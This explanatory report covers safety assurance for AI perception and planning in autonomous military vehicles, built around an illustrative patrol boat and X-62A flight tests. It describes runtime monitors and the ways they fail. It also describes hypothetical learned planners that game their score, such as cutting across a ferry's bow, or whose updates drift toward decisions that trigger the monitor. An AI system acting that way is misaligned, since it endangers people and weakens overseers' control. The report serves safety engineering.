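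In stage 4, developers train the model. They usually produce many candidates, and several may meet the requirements. They then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and phantom objects, and record their reasons in a log. They may also start from a network trained for another purpose, but they have to justify the reuse, because a network from a self-driving truck, for example, has probably learned little about low wooden hulls in a swell.

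Stage 5 is independent verification, with data that deliberately over-represent difficult cases, so the failure rate in these tests isn't the rate to expect at sea. Testers can also find the point of failure by adding artificial fog to the stop-sign images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then comparing that level with the fog the car is likely to meet. The boat's testers could do the same with glare and use the result to set the speed limit. Mathematical proof can show that small changes to an image won't change the network's output, but Paterson and colleagues note that the techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

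Stage 6 covers deployment. The computer on a vehicle is often smaller than the one used for development, so the team may have to store the network's numbers less precisely to make it fit. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the real hardware. It also keeps a log of assumptions, such as the camera model and the expected mix of inputs, and plans how to detect when one stops being true. On the boat, dried salt on a lens could make one false within hours.

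Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, a pedestrian braking system and a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. These cases show that people can follow the method, but not that it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. A project can therefore complete all six stages without settling whether its data were good enough.

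### Why military data run short

AMLAS assumes that a team can obtain the data it specifies, which is harder for a navy than for a carmaker. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors on new military footage from a European project. Only the project's partners can use this footage, which contains 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. By comparison, VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage from Chinese cities, has about 2.5 million labels.

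The military footage is also unbalanced. All 13 aerial videos come from a site in France, and all 67 ground videos come from Norway. If a detector does badly on the aerial videos, nobody can tell whether the cause is the viewpoint or the site. A harbour patrol would produce a more dangerous imbalance, with thousands of images of ferries for every image of an attacking speedboat.

Data also go out of date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The images may change while the labels stay correct, as when a system trained by day starts working at night. New classes may appear, or people may change what a label means. Military equipment is prone to all of these changes. A tank with an anti-drone cage welded over its turret no longer has the outline shown in last year's photographs.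 Retraining can help, but only after someone has collected and labelled new images. The main public benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar, MSTAR, dates from the late 1990s and covers ten vehicle types, including the Soviet T-62 and T-72 tanks.

Synthetic images can fill some gaps, and Paterson and colleagues use them to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images. But Hodge and colleagues warn that a generator trained on existing data can reinforce the biases in that data. If the navy has no photographs of a new attack boat, a generator is unlikely to supply the details that matter.

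### What an average hides

Even with good data, a high average score is weak evidence of safety. The boat's average of 1 late detection in 100, for example, hid a rate of 15 in 100 in glare. Averaging over video frames can also hide objects that are never detected. If a detector misses one stop sign in twenty completely but detects the others in every frame, it is right in 95% of frames, assuming each sign appears for equally long. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat accuracy or recall (the share of real objects detected) as a measure of safety, since even a 1% failure rate can lead to serious hazards.

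The usual benchmark score, average precision, combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes into one number. Paterson and colleagues set a minimum of 0.90 for the stop-sign detector but say the team must show that this minimum satisfies the original limits. That may be difficult, because a detector that misses signs can still reach 0.90 by raising fewer false alarms. The score can also be too low. Liezenga and colleagues found that detectors sometimes scored lower because they found a tank but drew a box that left out its gun barrel.

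Repeated looks could make up for a mediocre detector if its misses are independent. Suppose the example boat approaches a drifting craft at 15 m/s and gets five evenly spaced looks between 400 m and 255 m, each of which misses 10% of craft (all figures in this example are illustrative). The last look leaves 17 seconds for a turn that takes 14. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

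Glare makes the misses dependent, because it can hide a craft in every look. If it does this to a craft on the boat's path in 1 of 10,000 encounters, it adds 10 misses per 100,000 to the 1 that occurs by chance. The total of 11 per 100,000 is the camera figure used earlier in the collision allowance. Improving the detector so that it misses a craft in 5% of looks instead of 10% would make a chance miss in all five looks 32 times rarer, but would lower the total by only 9%. More looks in the same light don't help either, so the boat still needs its separate radar or a lower speed in glare.

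The acceptance test had already suggested that misses were not independent. Three of the five looks happen before the boat reaches 300 m, so if misses were independent, only 1 craft in 1,000 would still be undetected at that distance, but in the test, 1 in 100 was. Testers should therefore count encounters rather than frames, because 300 consecutive frames of one dinghy amount to a single test.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

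Some perception errors matter much more than others, so developers can train a detector to avoid the ones that cause accidents. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* by simulating the closed loop, the full cycle from sensing to action and back. For each situation *s* and perception error *e*, they calculated a risk *ρ(s, e)*, the future harm from making that error in that situation. Designers can base this risk on the average outcome or, more cautiously, on the worst outcomes.

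They used this risk in two ways. In training, a network normally adjusts itself to reduce a penalty for inaccuracy, called the loss. Corso and colleagues added the risk to it:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × *ρ(s, e)*

The constant *λ* sets how much the risk counts. They also collected more training data in situations where an error makes the most difference, using this weight:

*w(s)* = (risk of the worst error in *s*) − (risk of no error in *s*)

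A dinghy 300 m ahead of the example boat would get a high weight because detecting it now prevents a collision, but one 30 m ahead would get a low weight because at 15 m/s the boat will probably hit it even if the system detects it.

Corso and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated camera system that helps aircraft avoid each other. In all 1,000 test encounters, the aircraft would have come dangerously close without an avoiding manoeuvre. Choosing training data by risk reduced near-collisions by 33% compared with an ordinary detector, and adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%. The loss had only a slight effect by itself, so most of the benefit came from choosing better data. That is useful for a navy with limited days at sea to collect images.

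These results come from simulation, and Corso and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current situation, which excludes trackers that carry information from one frame to the next. The aircraft study treated false alarms as harmless to safety, but detecting a craft that isn't there could make the boat stop suddenly in front of a ferry, so the boat's risk calculation would have to include false alarms.

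### Perception contracts and run-time correction

Risk-driven training makes dangerous perception errors rarer, but it doesn't limit them as a perception contract does. The contract is a mathematical version of the interface contracts between the boat's parts. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions, both based on the set of outputs that perception may produce for each true state of the world. For a craft that is really 300 m away, for instance, the set might be every distance from 260 m to 320 m. The first condition, called conformance, is that the real perception always stays within the set. The second is that the controller keeps the system safe whichever output in the set it receives. If both conditions hold, the system stays safe despite imperfect perception.

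At sea, the boat has only the perception system's output, not the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by training a second network to estimate which true states could have produced a given output. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of those states. If the boat's camera reports a craft at 300 m and the true distance could be anything from 240 m to 330 m, the controller uses 240 m.

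They tested this in a driving simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with learned perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving time by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the guarantee didn't apply. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

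That is a large improvement with little downside, but about 1 estimate in 11 still broke the contract. The method is also less helpful when the camera reports nothing. In glare, the camera can miss a boat drifting 160 m ahead. If the planner always assumes the worst, it will slow down whenever the sun is low, and the designers had already arrived at that speed limit by simpler means.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that a contract also gives no measure of how safe the system is once perception breaks it. It instead models the probability of each perception output in each state and calculates the chance of an accident from that. Because the result is only as good as the model, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses data to build models that are, with high probability, at least as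 pessimistic as the real perception, and tries them on emergency braking. For the boat, an accident probability would be easier to compare with the collision allowance than a pass-or-fail contract.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Both approaches depend on data from conditions the developers thought of, so the boat also needs a way to identify out-of-distribution (unfamiliar) inputs. The detector's own confidence is a poor guide. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence.

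An out-of-distribution detector usually calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Hodge and colleagues review many ways to calculate this score. A simple one uses the highest probability the network gives to any class, on the theory that this probability will be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Others measure how far the input lies from the training data, often using the network's internal description of the image. Another trains a second network to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning sign.

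The threshold trades false alarms against misses. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, or about 500 hours of patrol, the example boat meets 10 craft that its detector has never learned to handle (illustrative figures):

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar craft that raise an alarm | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ordinary craft that raise an alarm | 99 of 990 | 10 of 990 |
| Time between alarms | 4.6 hours | 31 hours |

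With the low threshold, only 1 alarm in 12 is real. That is acceptable if the boat responds by slowing down for two minutes, but much worse if every alarm calls the supervisor, who will soon start to assume that alarms are false.

The surveys found several limits that a better threshold can't remove. Detectors are weakest on inputs that closely resemble the training data but mean something different. Unusual inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that was trained under white ceilings and may become uncertain under a black one, even though the colour has nothing to do with avoiding obstacles. Few of the papers they reviewed report how long the calculation takes, and even fewer give the worst case. The boat's timing contract requires perception data to be no more than 0.5 seconds old, so a slow detector could break it.

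Ferreira and colleagues add that familiar inputs can also produce wrong answers. The boat's training data may include thousands of images with a low sun, so that glare is familiar, and the detector can still miss the fishing boat. They recommend judging these monitors by how well they catch wrong answers instead of unusual images. That test is better for the boat because a missed craft is dangerous whether or not the image looks strange.

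### Making confidence mean something

A detector's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of the objects it reports with 90% confidence, about 90% should be real. Developers can measure calibration and correct the confidence scores, but the correction may hold only in conditions like those in which they took the measurements.

Conformal prediction is a more formal version of this. Suppose the team compares the boat's distance estimates with the true distances in 1,000 encounters and finds that 95% of the errors are below 40 m (illustrative figures). The boat can then report each distance as plus or minus 40 m, and that range will contain the true distance about 95% of the time. The team doesn't need to know how the network works, but the 95% rate only holds if new encounters resemble the measured ones. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*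 (2025) uses such ranges to keep a system away from unsafe actions, and criticises earlier perception models for lacking such formal bounds.

An uncertainty threshold that works in clear weather may fail in rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives developers a test for this using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Developers choose a threshold in one condition, apply it unchanged in another, and estimate a range for the resulting error rate. The performance target then either holds in the new condition, doesn't hold, or remains undetermined. The undetermined result stops a team from treating a lack of data as a pass.

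The boat can also use information from outside the image. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines a detector's uncertainty with measurements of fog, lighting and the sun's angle in a self-parking car. This suits the glare problem well because the boat can calculate the sun's position from its clock, compass and satellite navigation, then shorten its reported detection range before the camera misses anything.

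### Target recognition outside its training conditions

Detection is enough for avoiding a craft, but using a weapon also requires identifying the object. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition by imaging radar, says such systems should handle new kinds of target, unseen conditions and a shortage of labelled examples. Published results on these points are poor.

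Shaya tested how much of a network's success in identifying vehicles comes from the vehicle itself, using synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are built from radar echoes off the ground. The network identified 99.1% of MSTAR images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of background, and retrained the network. It still identified 73.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The background evidently differed between vehicle types, and the network could use it as a shortcut.

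A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% in the new scenes. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and did no better in the new scenes.

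Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the angles in the training data. It averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Gaps in the reference library are more worrying for a weapon. Shaya gave the network examples of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but examples of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified just 9% of the images of those ten correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the 30. It did much worse on the ten than when no type had examples at the test angle. An operator would therefore see the name of a known vehicle instead of "unknown". Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The system has the viewing angle, so it can pass an image to an analyst whenever the nearest reference image was taken from too different an angle.

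These are one researcher's experiments, mostly with one network design, and they don't use all the information in a radar signal. But tests with ordinary cameras support the same conclusion. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors, trained on civilian images, on their military footage. The best had an average precision of about 29% at finding people and vehicles. None reached 10% on a stricter version of the score for small objects filmed from the air. Further training on VisDrone improved the results on footage from the air but worsened them on footage from the ground. The example boat has to detect a fishing boat that is 28 pixels long, which counts as small in their benchmark because it is under 32 by 32 pixels.

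*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested image-recognition models on 18 types of military vehicle with parts of each picture hidden. Scattered obstructions such as snow and rain reduced accuracy more than a single solid one, and a model's accuracy on clear pictures didn't show how accurate it would be on obstructed ones. None of this proves that a system trained on plenty of military data would fail. But a navy shouldn't accept a supplier's benchmark score without tests in its own waters and from the angles its sensors will use, including tests on target types deliberately left out of training.

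### Why combatants are harder to recognise than objects

A picture of a boat usually contains enough information to identify it as a boat, but often not enough to show whether the people aboard are combatants. Under the law of war, that can depend on what they are doing, and fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack. One of two identical wooden boats may carry nets and the other explosives, and a fisherman may keep a rifle against pirates. Hodge and colleagues describe this general problem as a gap between meaning and features, in which very different things can have almost the same measurable features.

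Training data can't easily close that gap. Paterson and colleagues note that accurate labels are particularly hard to get when labelling requires judgement, and here the labeller would need to know who was aboard and what they intended. The correct label for the same image can also change, for example when a ceasefire begins. Liezenga and colleagues avoided this problem by merging military and civilian vehicles into one class. They accept that a person would have to judge the threat, and they didn't intend their models for operational use.

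Because attackers are rare, even a very good classifier can flag more civilian craft than hostile ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 craft near the harbour is hostile and the software classifies both hostile and civilian craft correctly 99% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the accuracy is far better than any result above. Among 100,000 craft, the software would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 civilian ones, so about ten of every eleven flagged craft would be civilian.

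The example boat's perception system should therefore report only what its sensors can support, such as a 7 m wooden hull closing at 5 m/s with two people on deck, along with its confidence in each item. It shouldn't label a craft "hostile" on the supervisor's display, because that judgement needs other evidence, such as an intelligence report or the craft's response to a warning.

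## Keep planning and control within safe limits

Even with a correct world model, the planner can make a dangerous decision. In the collision calculation, the example boat's planner did so in 3 of every 10,000 encounters, and the safety monitor caught 99% of those decisions. Testers can't try every situation a complicated planner will meet, especially if the planner is learned. Runtime assurance avoids this problem because engineers only have to verify the monitor and its backup manoeuvre, which are much simpler than the planner.

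### The four parts of runtime assurance

On an autonomous boat, runtime assurance combines a planner that nobody has fully verified, a backup manoeuvre such as stopping or turning away, a monitor and a switching rule. Several times a second, the monitor predicts what would happen if the boat followed the planner's commands for a moment longer and then began the backup manoeuvre. The switching rule leaves the planner in control as long as the manoeuvre would still work, and starts the manoeuvre just before it would be too late.

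The monitor only has to establish that the boat will still have a way out. It doesn't have to assess the planner's reasons for choosing a destination or whether the choice is a good one. *Architectures for Safe Autonomy* (Agrawal, 2025) compares this to the lift brake that Elisha Otis introduced in the 1850s, a spring that grips the shaft if the cable breaks, so passengers can ride without inspecting the cable.

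### The F-16 precedent

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory to prevent crashes in which a fighter pilot blacks out in a hard turn, or loses track of which way is up, and flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

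Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment before rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. Acting so late keeps it from interfering with ordinary low flying, and the pilot can override it. In one training flight, a student lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and the jet dived. The system rolled it upright and began to pull up, and the student came round in time to help.

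The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said in December 2026 that the American ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install it on two of its carrier jets.

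That count comes from the manufacturer and leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary pull-ups. But the individual saves are convincing, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up alone. The development tests are also strong evidence. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, which implies, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 560 pull-ups in conditions like those of the tests.

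The example boat has a harder problem than a jet avoiding the ground. Mountains stay where the map shows them, and the jet can usually escape by climbing. The boat has to avoid fishing boats, which move, don't appear on charts and may be on both sides of it at once. An F-16 pilot can also take over again after the pull-up, but the boat has nobody aboard, so it has to be safe when its backup manoeuvre ends.

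### Stopping distance and the choice of manoeuvre

Stopping is the obvious backup manoeuvre for a boat. With a steady deceleration *a* from speed *v*, the braking distance is *v*² ÷ 2*a*. The example boat can slow down at 0.5 m/s², and it takes two seconds to process the sensor data and reverse its engines. Its stopping distances are as follows (all figures for the boat in this section are illustrative):

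| Speed | Distance covered in the two-second delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 225 m | 255 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 100 m | 120 m |
| 4.7 m/s | 9 m | 22 m | 31 m |

If the boat detects a drifting craft at 300 m, it can stop from full speed with 45 m to spare. If glare reduces the detection range to 150 m, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 11 m/s or less.

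Stopping works badly against an approaching craft. The example boat needs 32 seconds to stop, including the delay, and in that time a craft approaching at 6 m/s covers 192 m. The two would need to start 447 m apart, far more than the detection range. With the craft approaching at the same speed, a 14-second avoiding turn needs only 294 m, not counting any delay. But a turn requires clear water to one side, which a narrow channel may not have.

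The monitor should therefore predict the outcome of several manoeuvres and count the boat as safe if at least one of them works. If none does, the monitor has intervened too late and can only choose the least harmful option. The manoeuvres also have to suit the place. In a ferry lane, for example, every manoeuvre has to end outside the lane.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

Control engineers have a mathematical version of this idea. They describe the boat by its state *x*, which includes its position, heading and speed. The state changes according to

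d*x*/d*t* = *f(x)* + *g(x)u*

where *u* is the command to the rudder and engines, *f* describes what the boat does without a command, and *g* describes how a command changes that. A safety function *h(x)* gives the margin to a limit. For the boat, *h* could be the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The states in which *h* is zero or more make up the constraint set. If there are several limits, *h* is the smallest of the margins.

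A set of states is **forward invariant** if a system that starts inside it stays inside it forever. The constraint set usually lacks this property. For example, at 15 m/s and 100 m from a rock, the boat is inside its limits with a positive margin, but it will hit the rock.

A **control barrier function** prevents this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Every command has to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

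where *α* is a constant that the designers choose. With *α* = 0.1 per second, the boat may approach at 10 m/s when it is 100 m away and at 1 m/s when it is 10 m away. The monitor looks for the command closest to the planner's that obeys the rule, usually by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second.

The rule works only if the boat can brake hard enough to follow it. At 150 m, the rule allows 15 m/s, but to stay within it from there, the boat would have to slow down at 1.5 m/s², three times what its engines can manage. Reducing *α* to 0.033 solves the problem in this simple case, because the boat then starts to slow down at 450 m. For an aircraft with many interacting variables and limited controls, it is much harder to find a function whose limits the aircraft can always meet.

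Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid searching for such a function by simulating the backup manoeuvre. Let *φ(θ, x)* be the state that the model predicts after *θ* seconds of the manoeuvre, which lasts *T* seconds. Let *b* be a second safety function, which is zero or more in states where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. The remaining margin is then

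*H(x)* = the smaller of *b(φ(T, x))* and the lowest value of *h(φ(θ, x))* for *θ* from 0 to *T*

*H* is zero or more only if the manoeuvre would stay within every limit and end somewhere safe. The states that meet this condition form the **implicit safe set**, called implicit because its boundary is not written down. The computer runs the simulation to check whether the current state is in the set. The set is forward invariant under the backup manoeuvre, because a vehicle partway through a successful manoeuvre can always complete the rest of it.

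If the example boat is travelling at full speed, a drifting craft is *d* metres ahead, and the boat's only possible manoeuvre is to stop, the margin is *H* = *d* − 255.

### Blending or switching

The remaining step is to use *H* to decide who controls the vehicle. Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *λ*) × *u*(desired) + *λ* × *u*(backup), with *λ* = exp(−*β* × max(0, *H*))

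The weight *λ* is the backup manoeuvre's share of control, and *β* sets how close to the limit the backup begins to matter. This is the effect on the boat at 15 m/s, with *β* = 0.02 per metre and a planner that wants to hold its speed:

| Distance to the craft | Margin *H* | *λ* | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 m | 200 m | 0.02 | 0.01 m/s² |
| 355 m | 100 m | 0.14 | 0.07 m/s² |
| 305 m | 50 m | 0.37 | 0.18 m/s² |
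| 255 m | 0 m | 1 | 0.5 m/s² |

As the boat slows, its stopping distance shrinks and the planner regains some control, so the boat approaches the limit more and more gently. But if perception first reports the craft at 300 m, *λ* jumps straight to 0.41 and the boat undergoes a sudden change.

Agrawal prefers switching from the planner to a backup manoeuvre. His method, gatekeeper, tests candidate plans that follow the planner for some seconds and then carry out the backup manoeuvre. It commits the vehicle to the safe plan that follows the planner for longest. If the next check finds no safe candidate, the vehicle continues with its current plan, which ends in the backup manoeuvre. In Agrawal's example of a helicopter mapping the edge of a wildfire, the helicopter flew faster and closer to the fire with gatekeeper than with a blending method.

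He objects that a blended system never executes the planner's command exactly, even when that command is safe. This is true of the formula, since *λ* never quite reaches zero, but the backup's share is only 2% at a margin of 200 m, which hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the planner wants to pass a rock on the left and the backup would turn right, an even blend steers straight at the rock. The mathematics still holds, because *λ* reaches 1 while the backup can still succeed, but the boat will have wasted its margin by then.

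Blending suits a crewed jet, where a sudden change of control disturbs the pilot. The example boat has no crew to disturb, and switching is easier to test because either the planner or the backup controls the boat at any moment. Switching is probably the better choice for avoiding collisions. Blending could still be useful for keeping the boat inside its patrol area, because it may have to follow a boundary for hours.

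### What the VISTA tests showed

Singletary and colleagues tried their blending method on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. The flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024, and the results appeared in March 2026. Over five flights and 14 test points, the software kept the jet within three kinds of limit, separately and in combination:

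- **Load factor:** between 0.2 and 4 g
- **Altitude:** between 18,700 and 22,700 feet
- **Position:** on one side of a geofence, an invisible boundary on the map

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which satisfies both the altitude and position limits. For the load factor, the software clipped the pilot's command. The pilots were told to try to break the limits. In one test, the pilot kept trying for ten minutes, at times banking towards the geofence while the software rolled the jet the other way.

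In the published results, the jet never crossed the geofence or left its altitude band. It exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because its response to a command is more complicated than the lag in the model. A small extra margin would fix that. The jet also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The backup gained control near the limit and moved the jet away, which gave the pilot more control to push it back. Reducing the pilot's share of control near the limit would dampen the motion, but the team had decided to preserve that share.

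The guarantee applies to the model, which treats the jet as a point mass and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. A vehicle can therefore stay within every limit in its monitor and still be in danger from something the monitor doesn't measure.

These are encouraging results from a demanding aircraft, but the sample is small. Even if the 14 test points were a random sample of real flying, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). Singletary also heads a company that turns this technology into products, so independent replication would be valuable.

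Although a person flew every test, the results are relevant to AI pilots because the software uses only the jet's state and the incoming command, whoever sends it. A pilot who is trying to break the limits is also a harder test than a well-trained network on an ordinary flight. But a network can send commands that no person would, such as full reversals many times a second, and the bobbing near the altitude limit suggests that a fast enough pilot could make it worse.

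*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did put a neural network in control, with a related monitor, but only in a simulation that used a detailed model of the same jet. In April 2026, the X-62A carried an AI agent from an outside supplier, and its crew tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to the Air Force Test Center.

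### How AI pilots were kept safe in the air

AI had flown the X-62A before the 2024 tests, under older and simpler protection. In December 2022, AI pilots from four research teams flew it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, an AI pilot flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI trained on billions of simulated fights and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. Those simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft, so the team added structural limits before live flying. The AI then flew 21 missions without a dogfight, and later fought defensively before it was allowed to attack. The jets often came within 2,000 feet of each other.

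In the air, the main protection was a set of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that the team left unchanged. The Air Current says they monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a similar experiment, notes that these limits are well within what the aircraft can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Edwards Air Force Base, where the trials took place, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

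Keeping the protections fixed also let the team improve the AI quickly. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that engineers sometimes changed the flight software within a day. The trips and the pilot stayed the same, so safety didn't depend on the software alone. A patrol boat programme could update its planner quickly too, as long as it leaves the monitor unchanged when it does.

More recent flights have made the AI's task more realistic but kept people on board. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A trials for lacking real sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents. The criticism about sensors is now out of date. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) describes 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026 in which the AI found its targets with an infrared sensor. In *Air Force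 begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, Stassis (2026) reports that AI agents also began flying other modified F-16s in July while pilots monitored them from the cockpit.

An uncrewed aircraft is a closer match for the example boat. In July 2023, neural networks flew an XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone. The drone's computer limited each command to a permitted range and disabled the network if the drone went outside its speed or altitude limits. The drone then levelled out and a remote pilot took control. The pilot could also disable the network at any time.

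Before the flight, the test team analysed these safeguards with STPA, the hazard analysis based on unsafe commands. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, call the safeguards "effective but imperfect". They report three weaknesses, which the boat's designers could easily repeat:

- **Limits on single commands.** The clipping took no account of dangerous combinations or of earlier commands, so the network could still swing the controls back and forth more and more violently. On the boat, full rudder and full throttle may each be acceptable, but not together.
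- **Fixed trip points.** The team couldn't easily change the altitude and speed at which the network was disabled, so it couldn't test the mechanism without flying up to the real limits. The boat's monitor should have a test setting that treats a line of buoys in open water as a harbour wall.
- **Poor feedback.** The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and the "autonomy mode" light didn't always mean that it was in control.

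The drone's design was already fixed by the time of the analysis, so the team had to compensate with test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

### What a monitor can't check

A monitor's predictions depend on the quality of its information, so a monitor that uses the planner's cameras will also miss whatever those cameras miss. Similarly, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. It therefore can't account for a mast that is missing from the database.

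Known errors are easier to handle than undetected objects. If the boat's distance estimates can be wrong by 40 m, the monitor can subtract 40 m from the margin. A drifting craft detected at 300 m then leaves a margin of 5 m instead of 45 m, *λ* is 0.90, and the boat brakes hard at once. This is safe, but braking hard for every dinghy would leave the boat little time to patrol.

Errors in the model have a similar effect. Suppose the boat is carrying extra fuel and slows down at 0.4 m/s² instead of the 0.5 m/s² the model assumes. Its stopping distance from full speed grows from 255 m to 311 m, which is longer than the detection range. The monitor would still report a margin that no longer existed. The crew ashore should measure the stopping distance regularly, and the monitor should compare each actual deceleration with the predicted value.

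Some safety rules have no simple geometric form. "Stay 50 m from other craft" translates directly into a function *h*, but "do not fire on civilians" doesn't, because no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. Designers could train a classifier and use its score as *h*, but the monitor would then depend on the kind of component it was meant to check.

A monitor can enforce the measurable parts of the rule for the gun. It can block the gun unless a current authorisation matches the target's position and image and the line of fire is clear of every other tracked craft. It can also keep the barrel from pointing at the harbour. An attack could still pass all these checks and hit a fisherman whom the supervisor had mistaken for a fighter.

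Weapons also lack a backup manoeuvre that is always safe. The example boat's monitor can treat holding fire as safe, but holding fire with a gun that defends a crewed ship could expose the crew to attack. The designers of such a weapon would have to weigh the risks of firing and not firing in advance, because a barrier function can't determine which risk is more acceptable.

### Planners that learn

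Developers can train a planner to imitate skilled people. According to Guan and colleagues, the main weakness of this approach is that once the planner drifts slightly from what a person would have done, it enters situations that are rare in the training data. It handles those worse, so it drifts further. If every coxswain in the recordings passed a breakwater at 80 m or more, the boat's planner has no example of how to recover at 40 m. Adding artificial mistakes and their corrections to the training data helps the planner learn to recover.

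Developers can also train the planner by trial and error in a simulator that scores its results. The planner then learns whatever behaviour earns points. When the AI fighter pilots trained without structural limits, nothing in their training discouraged manoeuvres that would have broken a real jet. A patrol boat that earns points only for staying near suspicious craft might cut across a ferry's bow to stay close to one.

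An agent that performs well in simulation may also perform worse on the real vehicle. In tests of missile-evading AI on the X-62A, Lockheed Martin tried algorithms that measure how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated performance (The Aviationist, 2026). The boat could use a similar check, treating a growing difference between its simulated and real paths as a warning even if the monitor had never intervened.

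A monitor makes a learned planner much safer, but the planner's quality still matters. If developers train the planner with the monitor switched on and don't penalise interventions, nothing in the training discourages decisions that trigger them. Suppose retraining raises the rate of dangerous decisions from 3 to 30 in 10,000 encounters. A monitor that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous decisions then lets through 30 collisions per million encounters instead of 3, which is six times the allowance. The team should therefore count interventions after every update and treat a rise as a fault in the planner, even if nothing has gone wrong at sea.

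### Planners that take instructions in words

Some newer driving systems, known as vision-language-action (VLA) systems, combine camera images with a language model so that a passenger can tell the car what to do. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that free-form instructions create a new kind of hazard. A car could obey an order to reverse without checking whether someone is standing behind it.

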